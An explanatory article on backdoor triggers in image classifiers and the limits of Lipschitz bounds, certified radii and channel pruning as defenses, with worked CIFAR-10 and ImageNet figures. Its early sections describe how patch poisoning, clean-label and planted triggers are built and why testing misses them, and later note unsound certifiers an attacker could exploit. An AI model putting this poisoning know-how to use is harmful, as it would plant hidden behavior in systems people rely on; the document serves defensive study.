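# Lipschitz bounds, monotonicity and randomized smoothing as limits on hidden triggers in neural networks

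## Hidden triggers and how their size is measured

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input feature that makes a trained model behave in a way its users did not intend, while the model acts normally without it. In an early and much-copied demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained detectors that read American traffic signs nearly as accurately as one without a backdoor, but misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

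Many defenses try to detect the trigger, either in the training data or in the trained network. Others try to prevent triggers up to some size from working by restricting how the network can respond to its input. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. A monotone model's score never falls when specified features are added or increased. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single prediction with a majority vote among its predictions on noisy copies of the input, and related schemes take the vote among many models trained on different, or differently noised, parts of the training data. Most of the resulting guarantees hold only for changes up to a certain size, so using them requires a way to calculate the size of a trigger.

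### A patch in the corner

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a network that classifies the images receives 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker overwrites a 3 by 3 pixel square in the corner of some training images with a fixed pattern, relabels those images "airplane" and changes nothing else about the training. The network learns the patch because it predicts the label perfectly on the altered images, while the rest of the picture doesn't help predict it. After training, the network classifies a cat as an airplane if the image contains the patch, but still classifies it as a cat otherwise.

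This is called poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples to alter what the trained model does. Poisoning can also work without false labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can alter the images but not their labels. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

A planted trigger is one put in by whoever trains the model or edits its weights, with no need for poisoned data from outside. Gu and colleagues, for example, allow their attacker to change the learning rate or batch size, or to set the network's weights by hand. The network that reaches the user may behave exactly as it would if the trigger had come from poisoned data, but different guarantees apply.

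### Why ordinary testing misses it

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, poisoning 10% of the images. On held-out images without the patch, the clean network was right 79.04% of the time and the backdoored one 78.90%. The usual measure of the attack is the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. It was 97.30% for the backdoored network and about 10% for the clean one, which is roughly what one would expect if the patch did nothing and a tenth of the images already belonged to that class.

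On a test set of 10,000 images, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is 14 images. Chance alone moves a score of this kind by about 0.4 points. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean digits than the network without a backdoor, and some made fewer. A larger test set of the same kind would not help detect the backdoor, since none of its images would carry the patch either. The attacker chooses a trigger that is rare in normal operation because, as NIST notes in its glossary, users would otherwise become suspicious.

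A tester trying patches could easily guess a white square, but an arbitrary pattern of 27 values at the usual 256 brightness levels has about 10^65 possibilities, even at a single position in the image. Searching with the network's own gradients is much more efficient, but Abad and colleagues found that the simplest version can mislead. They changed each image step by step in whatever direction worked most against the correct answer. The backdoored networks made many mistakes, but the attacker's class was among the least common wrong answers. The search had crossed the nearest decision boundary, and the backdoor was usually behind a different one. Finding few errors toward "airplane" therefore doesn't rule out an airplane trigger.

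Finding the trigger and training it away is not enough either. When the same researchers applied a repair method called BAN to their CIFAR-10 networks, the success rate of the original triggers fell to between 8% and 21%. But a new search, steered along the internal direction in which the old trigger had pushed the network, still reached the attacker's class on 74% to 87% of images. Some of that success may not come from the original trigger's effect, because a determined search can usually push a network with no hidden trigger into a chosen class too, and steering the search along one internal direction does not fully separate the two effects. In either case, a guarantee about one known pattern is of little use to a defender, who needs one that covers every change up to some size.

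### Two questions

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit would alter a given prediction. The limit can apply to changes in the input or in the training data, and a claim of certified robustness against backdoors is hard to interpret without knowing which.

Suppose first that the limit applies to the input. Let f be the finished model, x the input and d the distance between inputs. The certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r. If the patch is smaller than r, the patched cat gets the same label as the plain cat, regardless of who trained the network or on what data. The same proof excludes adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool a network nobody has tampered with. This is a demanding requirement, because ordinary networks have many such weaknesses and the certificate has to exclude them all.

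When the limit applies to the training data, the question is whether two models agree on the same input, one trained on the poisoned data and one trained without the poisoning. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the first certification method for backdoor attacks, requires a test image carrying the trigger to get the same label from the model trained on the poisoned data as from a model trained on that data with the trigger patterns removed. This definition removes only the patterns and keeps the attacker's labels, so it doesn't cover attacks that work by changing labels alone.

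Researchers can make this comparison directly when they run the attack themselves. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) pairs clean CIFAR-10 networks with backdoored twins that have the same architecture, settings and random seed and differ only in the poisoned training data. One of its attacks still uses the 3 by 3 white patch in the corner. A defender cannot train the clean twin because they don't know which images were poisoned. The certificate avoids this problem by covering every training set within the stated limit of the defender's own, which includes the clean set if the poisoning stayed within that limit.

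The two kinds of limit also guard against different attackers. A limit that applies to the training data guards against someone who supplies data, for instance by publishing a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face, one of the scenarios that Abad and colleagues consider. The defender has to run the training, or at least know that it ran as described. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds the effect of poisoned examples on a known training procedure, assumes that the attacker may know the architecture, the starting weights and all the data, but cannot change the procedure. A dishonest contractor or the publisher of a downloadable model need not follow any procedure. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, lists malicious code slipped into the training software as another route. Only a certificate on the finished model helps against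 these three attackers, and the user must compute it with software that the attacker has not touched.

Many users fall between these cases, downloading a network and retraining part of it on their own data. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish images and 61.6% of those carrying the trigger. A network retrained in the same way from a clean American one correctly classified 70.2% of the images with the trigger. A correct proof that nobody could have gained anything by poisoning the Swedish data would not have ruled out this backdoor, because the response to the trigger was already in the downloaded weights.

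### What a certificate proves

A certificate's certified radius is the largest input change it covers. Calculating the radius often starts from the margin, the gap between the predicted class's score and the next highest score. If "cat" scores highest at 0.7 and "dog" is next at 0.2, the margin is 0.5. Turning the margin into a radius also requires a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes, because without one, a tiny input change could erase even a large margin.

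If the certified radius is 0.3, a change of size 0.31 may still leave the prediction the same, because 0.3 may only be the largest radius the method could prove. A small radius is therefore weak evidence of a trigger, and a radius of zero may only mean that the method is crude.

Researchers report a model's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which the certificate reaches a stated limit. Suppose a network classifies 7,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 4,000 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 40%. At a limit of zero, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as the limit grows. The attack success rate, by contrast, measures how well one particular trigger worked in an experiment, so a model with a low rate may still have another trigger that works perfectly. Certified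 accuracy covers all triggers up to the limit, but only on the test images, so a new image needs its own certificate.

The word "correctly" in that definition matters because a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input may come with a certificate that it will stay wrong throughout the neighborhood. The extreme case is a program that answers "airplane" to everything. No change of any size alters its answer, so its certified radius is infinite on every image, but with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is 10%.

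The user of a deployed system with a hidden trigger often sees only the patched image, and so has to certify the answer "airplane" for what is really a cat. This certificate is still useful because the distance between the patched and clean images is the same in both directions. If the certified radius at the patched image is larger than the patch size, the clean image lies within that radius and is also labeled "airplane". The model is then wrong about this cat with or without the patch, and the trigger has had no effect. If the patch does change the answer, no valid certificate at either image can reach the other, so a working trigger of size 2.6 keeps the certified radius below 2.6 at both images.

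### How big is the patch?

A norm turns a change into a single length. Let δ be the list of 3,072 differences between the patched image and the original. Three norms do most of the work in this field:

- L0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same.)
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
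- L-infinity is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.

The patch covers nine pixels with three channels each, so it changes 27 values. If each value changes by 0.5, the L2 size is √(27 × 0.25) = √6.75, or about 2.6. The table compares this with some other changes to the same image.

| Change to a 32 by 32 color image | L0 (values changed) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch, every channel changed by 0.5 | 27 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
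| One color pixel, fully flipped | 3 | at most 1.7 | at most 1 |
| One color pixel, every channel changed by 75/255 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Faint pattern, every value changed by 0.03 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Faint noise, every value changed by up to 0.04 | up to 3,072 | up to 2.2 | up to 0.04 |

The pixel changed by 75/255 is one of the test triggers in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025). *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses the limit of 0.04 for an existing noise-based attack.

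The flipped pixel and the faint pattern are practically the same size in L2, but the pattern is about a thousand times larger in L0, and the pixel is over thirty times larger in L-infinity. A certificate against L-infinity changes of up to 0.05 would therefore rule out the pattern but be no use against the pixel, while one against changes to any five values would rule out the pixel but be no use against the pattern. Nobody can check a claim that a network is "robust to small triggers" without knowing which norm it refers to.

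A reported size should also include the scale. A radius of 0.5 with pixels from 0 to 1 becomes 127.5 with pixels from 0 to 255, and L0 sometimes counts pixels instead of values, which gives 9 for the patch instead of 27. The size also depends on the image underneath. An opaque white patch changes all 27 values by 1 on a black corner, for an L2 size of 5.2, but changes nothing on a corner that is already white. An attacker can reduce the L2 size by making the patch partly transparent. At a blending weight of 0.2, no value changes by more than 0.2, so the L2 size is at most about 1.04, though the L0 size on the black corner is still 27.

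A limit in one norm can sometimes be converted into a looser limit in another. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses the rule that a change to d values, none larger than ε, has an L2 size of at most √d × ε. With 3,072 values, √d is about 55, so a limit of 0.03 per value becomes an L2 limit of about 1.7. An L2 limit gives no useful limit on L0, because a very small L2 change can still touch every value in the image. The paper's CIFAR-10 backdoor experiments allow an L2 change of 0.5 per image. Within that limit, a 3 by 3 patch could shift each of its values by a little under 0.1, while the single pixel changed by 75/255 has an L2 size of 0.51 and slightly exceeds it.

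When the limit applies to the training data, one can count the poisoned examples or add up their changes. Weber and colleagues add up the changes by taking the square root of the sum of the squared L2 sizes of all the patterns. If 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (5,000 images) each carry a patch of size 2.6, the total is √(5,000 × 6.75), or about 184. The same attack has size 2.6 for one certificate and 184 for another, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Rose and Oprea set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each example, and any change to the test image.

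The size of some triggers is hard to measure. The WaNet attack warps the whole image so slightly that people barely notice, but most edges in the picture move, which may change many pixel values. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that for such triggers it is not always possible to name a distance measure under which the change is small. Triggers defined by meaning, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face, fit these measures even less well.

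Text needs a different measure, because a word cannot be shifted by 0.03. The usual choice is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Inserting one word at the start of a sentence gives an edit distance of 1, whereas a position-by-position comparison would show a difference at nearly every position, because each later word moves along by one. The unit can be a character, a word or a token (the fragment of text that a language model processes as one symbol), and a radius is meaningful only when the unit is known. NIST cites text triggers at the level of characters, words and whole sentences. Swapping one letter is a single edit, while adding an eight-word sentence takes eight word edits or forty-odd character edits.

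Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A paraphrase may change nearly every word and keep the meaning, while a one-word edit can reverse it. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word has to give "the film is good" and "the film is not good" the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

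## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a classifier

A margin becomes a certified radius once there is a limit on how fast the scores can change, and the Lipschitz constant is that limit. For a function F it is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for L2 length. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input started. A label can't obey a rule like this, because it jumps from "cat" to "airplane" at the decision boundary with nothing in between. When Brau and colleagues call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean the scores from which it picks the label.

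### The smallest trigger that could work

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score F, positive for "cat" and negative for "airplane". Suppose the score is +a on a clean picture of a cat and −b on the same picture with a trigger. The trigger has then moved the score by a + b. The score can move by at most L times the size of the trigger, so

trigger size ≥ (a + b) / L.

With L = 1, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the trigger's L2 size must be at least 0.7. This bound excludes the single pixel changed by 75/255, whose size is 0.51, but not the 3 by 3 patch, whose size is 2.6.

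A defender usually has only one of the two images. With the clean image, they can prove a radius of a/L, or 0.6, because the score must fall to zero before the label can flip. With the triggered image, they can prove a radius of b/L, or 0.1. The sum of the two radii can never exceed the distance between the images, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

A classifier with more classes produces a list of scores, and the question is how quickly a rival can overtake the winner. Suppose a change to the input moves the list of scores by a distance D. The gap between "cat" and "dog" shrinks most if all of D goes into lowering "cat" and raising "dog" by equal amounts. Each score then moves by D/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2 × D. Since D is at most L times the size of the input change, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the prediction:

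certified radius = margin / (L√2).

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, credit the margin certificate to a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku and others. With "cat" at 0.7, "dog" at 0.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Covering the 3 by 3 patch would require a margin of about 3.7. The factor √2 is specific to the L2 norm. In Brau and colleagues' general formula, it becomes 2 for L-infinity, because the winner's score can then fall by the full distance while the rival's rises by the same amount.

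### Checking an answer at deployment

To use the certificate, the user picks the trigger size ε that they want to exclude. They run the network once on the image they received, subtract the second-highest score from the highest and divide by L√2 to get the radius. No trigger smaller than this radius can have caused the answer. This holds whether or not the image carries a trigger, because the distance between the clean image and the triggered one is the same in both directions. If the radius is larger than ε, the user accepts the answer. Otherwise they reject it or pass the image to a person.

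GloRo, a design that Brau and colleagues describe, builds this check into the network by adding a "don't know" class. Its score is the second-highest score among the original classes plus L√2 × ε. The network certifies the image at ε exactly when the top original class scores higher than "don't know".

A large radius on a received image does not show that the image is clean. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network (one with L = 1) has a hidden trigger, and "cat" beats "airplane" by 1.0 on a clean image of a cat. A trigger patch that moves the image a distance of 2.6 can change that gap by up to 3.7, so "airplane" may win by 2.7 on the patched image. The radius there is then about 1.9. The certificate is correct, because the clean image lies outside that radius. But a user who had set ε to 1 would accept "airplane", since the radius is larger than ε.

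### Why a small constant excludes nothing by itself

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have a hidden trigger, even though its scores can't change faster than its input. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows this by rescaling. Every ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, usually unknown. Dividing all its scores by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing which score is highest, so every label stays the same. For example, a backdoored network with L = 200 can be rescaled to have a constant of 1, and its accuracy and attack success rate will be unchanged.

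Dividing the scores by T doesn't change the certified radius either, because it divides both the margin and L by T, and the radius depends only on their ratio (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*). The Lipschitz constant on its own therefore carries no information about triggers. The paper on the *BAN* defense suggests that a small trigger that flips the output can be related to a high Lipschitz constant, which is true when the networks being compared have similar margins.

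Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Reducing the ResNet's Lipschitz constant to 1 would require dividing its scores by at least 103, which would shrink its margin to 0.1 or less.

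For classification, Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz score can fit any labeling, however abrupt, as long as the regions with different labels don't touch. For two classes, the proof uses the signed distance function, which scores each picture by its distance to a boundary midway between the regions, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. In the case of the patch, one region contains the pictures that carry it, and the other contains those whose corner differs from it by at least some fixed amount.

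If two pictures are on the same side of the boundary, their distances to it differ by at most the distance between the pictures, by the triangle inequality. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the length of that line. In both cases the score changes by no more than the input does, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The sign of the score detects the patch perfectly. The paper extends the construction to any number of classes, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier can have a flawless patch trigger.

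Training can also find intricate 1-Lipschitz functions. Béthune and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, with random ones and trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the result. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels. A hidden trigger that makes the network classify any image with a certain patch as an airplane is a much simpler rule to learn.

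The protection therefore depends entirely on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. If a network responds to the patch, the radii at a clean image and its patched copy add up to at most 2.6, so they can't both exceed 1.3. A method that achieved radii above 1.3 on nearly all inputs, including patched ones, would rule out this trigger. A typical radius of 0.3 is far too small to do so.

### Bounding the constant of a whole network

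Computing L exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network, so in practice people use an upper bound. The certified radius is still valid with an upper bound, but would not be with an underestimate. A loose upper bound does make the radius smaller than it could be. If the true constant is 2 and the bound is 10, the radius is five times smaller.

The standard bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies a simple function, the activation, to the result. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives the short derivation. Before the activation, the outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by W(x − x′), because b cancels. The Lipschitz constant of this step is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector,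 called the spectral norm or largest singular value of W. Common activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. If one layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. With such activations, the bound for the whole network is therefore the product of the layers' spectral norms.

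This product is often far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the bound is about a million. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a network with 110 purely linear layers, whose constant is about 235 and whose bound is about 10^10. With a margin of 10, the true constant would give a radius of 0.03, and the bound would give less than a billionth.

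The product is also loose because of how it treats activations. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product is valid for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Some tighter bounds do use this fact, but they take more computation.

Useful certificates require controlling the Lipschitz constant during training, not just bounding it more tightly afterwards, because ordinary training drives the true constant up. Béthune and colleagues prove that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as its cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training, goes to zero. Larger margins keep lowering the loss, and the easiest way to get them is to scale up the weights. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights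 grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at around 99%.

### Keeping every layer at 1

The most common approach is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product is at most 1 as well.

Spectral normalization does this by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm. A milder version, used in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, rescales the matrix after each training update only if its norm exceeds a chosen cap. Both need the spectral norm, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. This method starts with an arbitrary vector, repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by W's transpose, and rescales it to length 1 after each multiplication. The vector gradually turns toward the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it gives the estimate of the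 norm.

But power iteration approaches the norm from below. If the program stops early, it underestimates the constant and reports a radius that is too large. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. In one of the paper's demonstrations, according to Brau and colleagues, GloRo's reference program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

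Since the publisher of a model may be the attacker, a user who downloads a supposedly 1-Lipschitz network should recompute the norm of every layer with a method that never underestimates it. Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector, is one such method.

Another drawback of capping only the largest singular value is that the smaller ones can shrink the signal. Singular values are a matrix's stretching factors in different directions. If each of 30 layers multiplies the signal in some direction by 0.8, about a thousandth of it is left at the end. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, keeps all singular values close to 1 because small ones weaken the gradients that training relies on. Small singular values also reduce the margin, because the network may respond much less to the input than its Lipschitz constant allows.

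A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so a stack of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the product bound is exact. Several methods keep the weights orthogonal during training.

- **A penalty.** The training loss includes a term that grows with the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, since the two are equal for an orthogonal matrix. This is simple, but the weights only come close to orthogonal, so the constant isn't strictly guaranteed.
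- **A formula.** Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses an orthogonal matrix computed from it, for instance the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. Every θ gives a valid layer. The price is that each training step has to compute the formula and its derivatives for every layer.
- **Movement along the orthogonal matrices.** The weights start out orthogonal, and the optimizer takes only steps that keep them so.

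One popular formula, the Björck iteration, repeatedly replaces W with 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW. Each step turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

Image networks need more work because most of their layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) over the picture. A 3 by 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels has only 36,864 weights, but on a 32 by 32 input it acts as a matrix with more than four billion entries. Making that matrix orthogonal directly isn't practical, so researchers build kernels from smaller orthogonal pieces, or transform the picture into frequencies, where the convolution splits into many small matrices that they can make orthogonal one at a time.

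The ReLU activation function shortens a vector whenever it replaces a negative number with zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of numbers or take absolute values, neither of which changes the vector's length.

### Training for a margin

With the Lipschitz constant fixed at 1, the radius depends only on the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin may give certificates that are correct but close to zero. The simplest remedy is a hinge loss. For a target radius ε, the loss is L√2 × ε minus the margin of the correct class, or zero once the margin reaches L√2 × ε. For a radius of 0.42 and L = 1, the required margin is about 0.6.

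Other losses use cross-entropy but first subtract an offset from the correct class's score, so the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by at least the offset. They also divide the scores by a number called the temperature. Béthune and colleagues argue that a badly chosen temperature, more than the constraint itself, gave 1-Lipschitz networks their reputation for low accuracy. After tuning the temperature, or the margin in a hinge loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

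Temperature matters because cross-entropy, unlike the certificate, depends on the scale of the scores. It treats a margin of 0.3 as near-indecision and a margin of 10 as near-certainty. A network with L = 1 can't produce margins of 10 on images this close together, so training keeps pushing for larger margins on images that it already classifies correctly, at the expense of the difficult ones. Raising L has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the constant fixed at different values and the loss otherwise unchanged:

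| Constant enforced in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| No limit | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

The tightest constraint did not give the highest certified accuracy, because a network can't have a certified correct answer on an image it misclassifies. Raising L above 4 increased accuracy but reduced the provable radius. An offset involves the same trade-off. With Chiron and colleagues' method, which adjusts L during training, an offset of 3 raised certified accuracy from 34.5% to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%.

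The row for L = 128 also shows how much a certificate can understate robustness. Only 0.8% of images have a certificate at 0.14, but 32.8% withstood a standard set of attacks with perturbations more than three times that size. Most of those images are probably safe at 0.14, and the proof is too weak to establish it. Withstanding the attacks doesn't prove that an image is safe, though, because a search can miss a trigger.

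### LipNeXt

Until recently, Lipschitz networks were small, most with at most 32 million parameters, and did poorly on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to one and two billion parameters, mainly by reducing the computation needed to train orthogonal weights.

The method updates a matrix by moving it along the set of orthogonal matrices, so it stays orthogonal. Similarly, a point on a circle stays on the circle when it is rotated about the center, but leaves it when pushed in a straight line.

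1. Compute the ordinary gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter the loss fastest.
2. Subtract the part that points away from the orthogonal matrices. What remains describes a small rotation, in the form of a matrix A whose transpose is −A.
3. Multiply the current weights by the exponential of A. This exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too.

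Computing the exponential exactly takes a lot of computation, but large networks train in small steps, so A is small and the sum of the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … is nearly exact. The errors build up, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.28 fell from 58.8% to 57.2%.

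The network also has to combine information from neighboring pixels. Standard attention, which transformers use for this, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the picture wrapping around at its edges, preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses its orthogonal matrices for the rest of the mixing. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

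The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at each radius that Hu and colleagues report. The radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Network | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | |
| ImageNet, 1 billion, trained for radius 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% | | | |
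| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | | | |
| ImageNet, 1 billion, trained for radius 1 | 40.2% | | | | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | | | | 22.4% |

The gain over earlier work is largest on ImageNet at radius 1, where an earlier Lipschitz network had reached 14.2%. At radius 0.14 the gain is small, because BRONet, a network with 86 million parameters that also used generated images, had already reached 40.7%. A larger network doesn't always help at the larger radii, which matter most for triggers. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 45.9% at radius 0.42, compared with 43.3% for the larger LipNeXt. An older design called AOL reached 49.0%, though its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

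The 3 by 3 patch has a size of 2.6, about 18 times the smallest of these radii and six times 0.42. To fit within 0.42, a patch of that shape could shift each of its 27 values by only about 0.08, or 21 of the usual 255 brightness steps. A pattern spread evenly over the whole image could shift each value by about two steps. Even the single pixel changed by 75/255 slightly exceeds 0.42.

At radius 1, the certificate would cover that pixel, and it would cover the patch if each value shifted by at most 0.19. But a user who accepted only answers with this certificate would get a correct answer for 22.4% of ImageNet's test images. The comparison also favors the defender, since ImageNet images are bigger and an attacker may want a trigger that stays visible in them. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a patch that covers the same share of the image measures 21 by 21 pixels. If each of its values changes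 by 0.5, the change has an L2 size of about 18.

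## Using sensitivity to find triggers in a trained network

An ordinary downloaded network comes with no useful Lipschitz bound, but a user can still measure how sensitive its parts are. A small patch that makes the network classify a cat as an airplane must cause a large change somewhere inside it, so an unusually sensitive part may be the one that responds to the trigger. These measurements don't guarantee anything about any prediction. The method has to be judged by experiments that test whether removing the suspicious parts stops known triggers from working.

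### Pruning the most sensitive channels

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for the trigger in individual channels. A channel here is one of the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs, each computed with its own set of weights. The path from the input image to one channel is a function with a Lipschitz constant of its own. For channel k in layer l, an upper bound on that constant is

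σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁) × ‖wₖ‖,

where σ is the spectral norm of a whole layer and ‖wₖ‖ is the norm of the weights that produce channel k. All channels in a layer share every factor except the last, so ranking them requires only ‖wₖ‖.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the bound is related to triggers by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. They ran the test images through the network with and without the patch and averaged the change in each channel. In some layers a few channels changed far more than the others, and most of those channels also had abnormally high bounds. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat this measurement, but can compute the bounds from the weights alone.

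The repair takes three steps in each layer:

1. Compute the norm of every channel's weights.
2. Take the mean and the standard deviation of these norms.
3. Set to zero the weights of every channel whose norm exceeds the mean plus u standard deviations.

The only setting is u, which defaults to 3 on CIFAR-10. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, 63 with a norm of 1 and one with a norm of 2. The mean norm is about 1.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the threshold is about 1.39 and the rule removes the channel with a norm of 2.

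Across seven attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. The most successful attack after pruning, which generates a different trigger for each image, still worked 9.9% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%. The method needed no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best competing method in the CIFAR-10 test, which retrains the network on 500 clean images, left an average success rate of 4.3%.

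The choice of u matters more than you would guess from these averages. As u falls, the success rate usually drops well before accuracy does, but the range of u where this happens differs between networks. The best value for VGG-16, an older image network, was about 9, and that value did not work on the other architectures. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much accuracy falls as they lower u, but not whether the trigger still works.

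### Why a sensitive channel is only a clue

The channel figure isn't a strict bound, because Zheng and colleagues approximate the norm of each convolution. They rearrange its weights into a small matrix and take the spectral norm of that, which is much faster than working with the full convolution. For a 3 by 3 kernel of nine ones applied to a single input channel, the rearranged matrix is a row of nine ones, with a norm of 3. On a uniform picture, however, the kernel multiplies the brightness by 9 everywhere except at the edges. A kernel with a single entry of 3 and eight zeros also gets an estimate of 3, which is exact. The approximation can therefore change the ranking of channels as well as their values.

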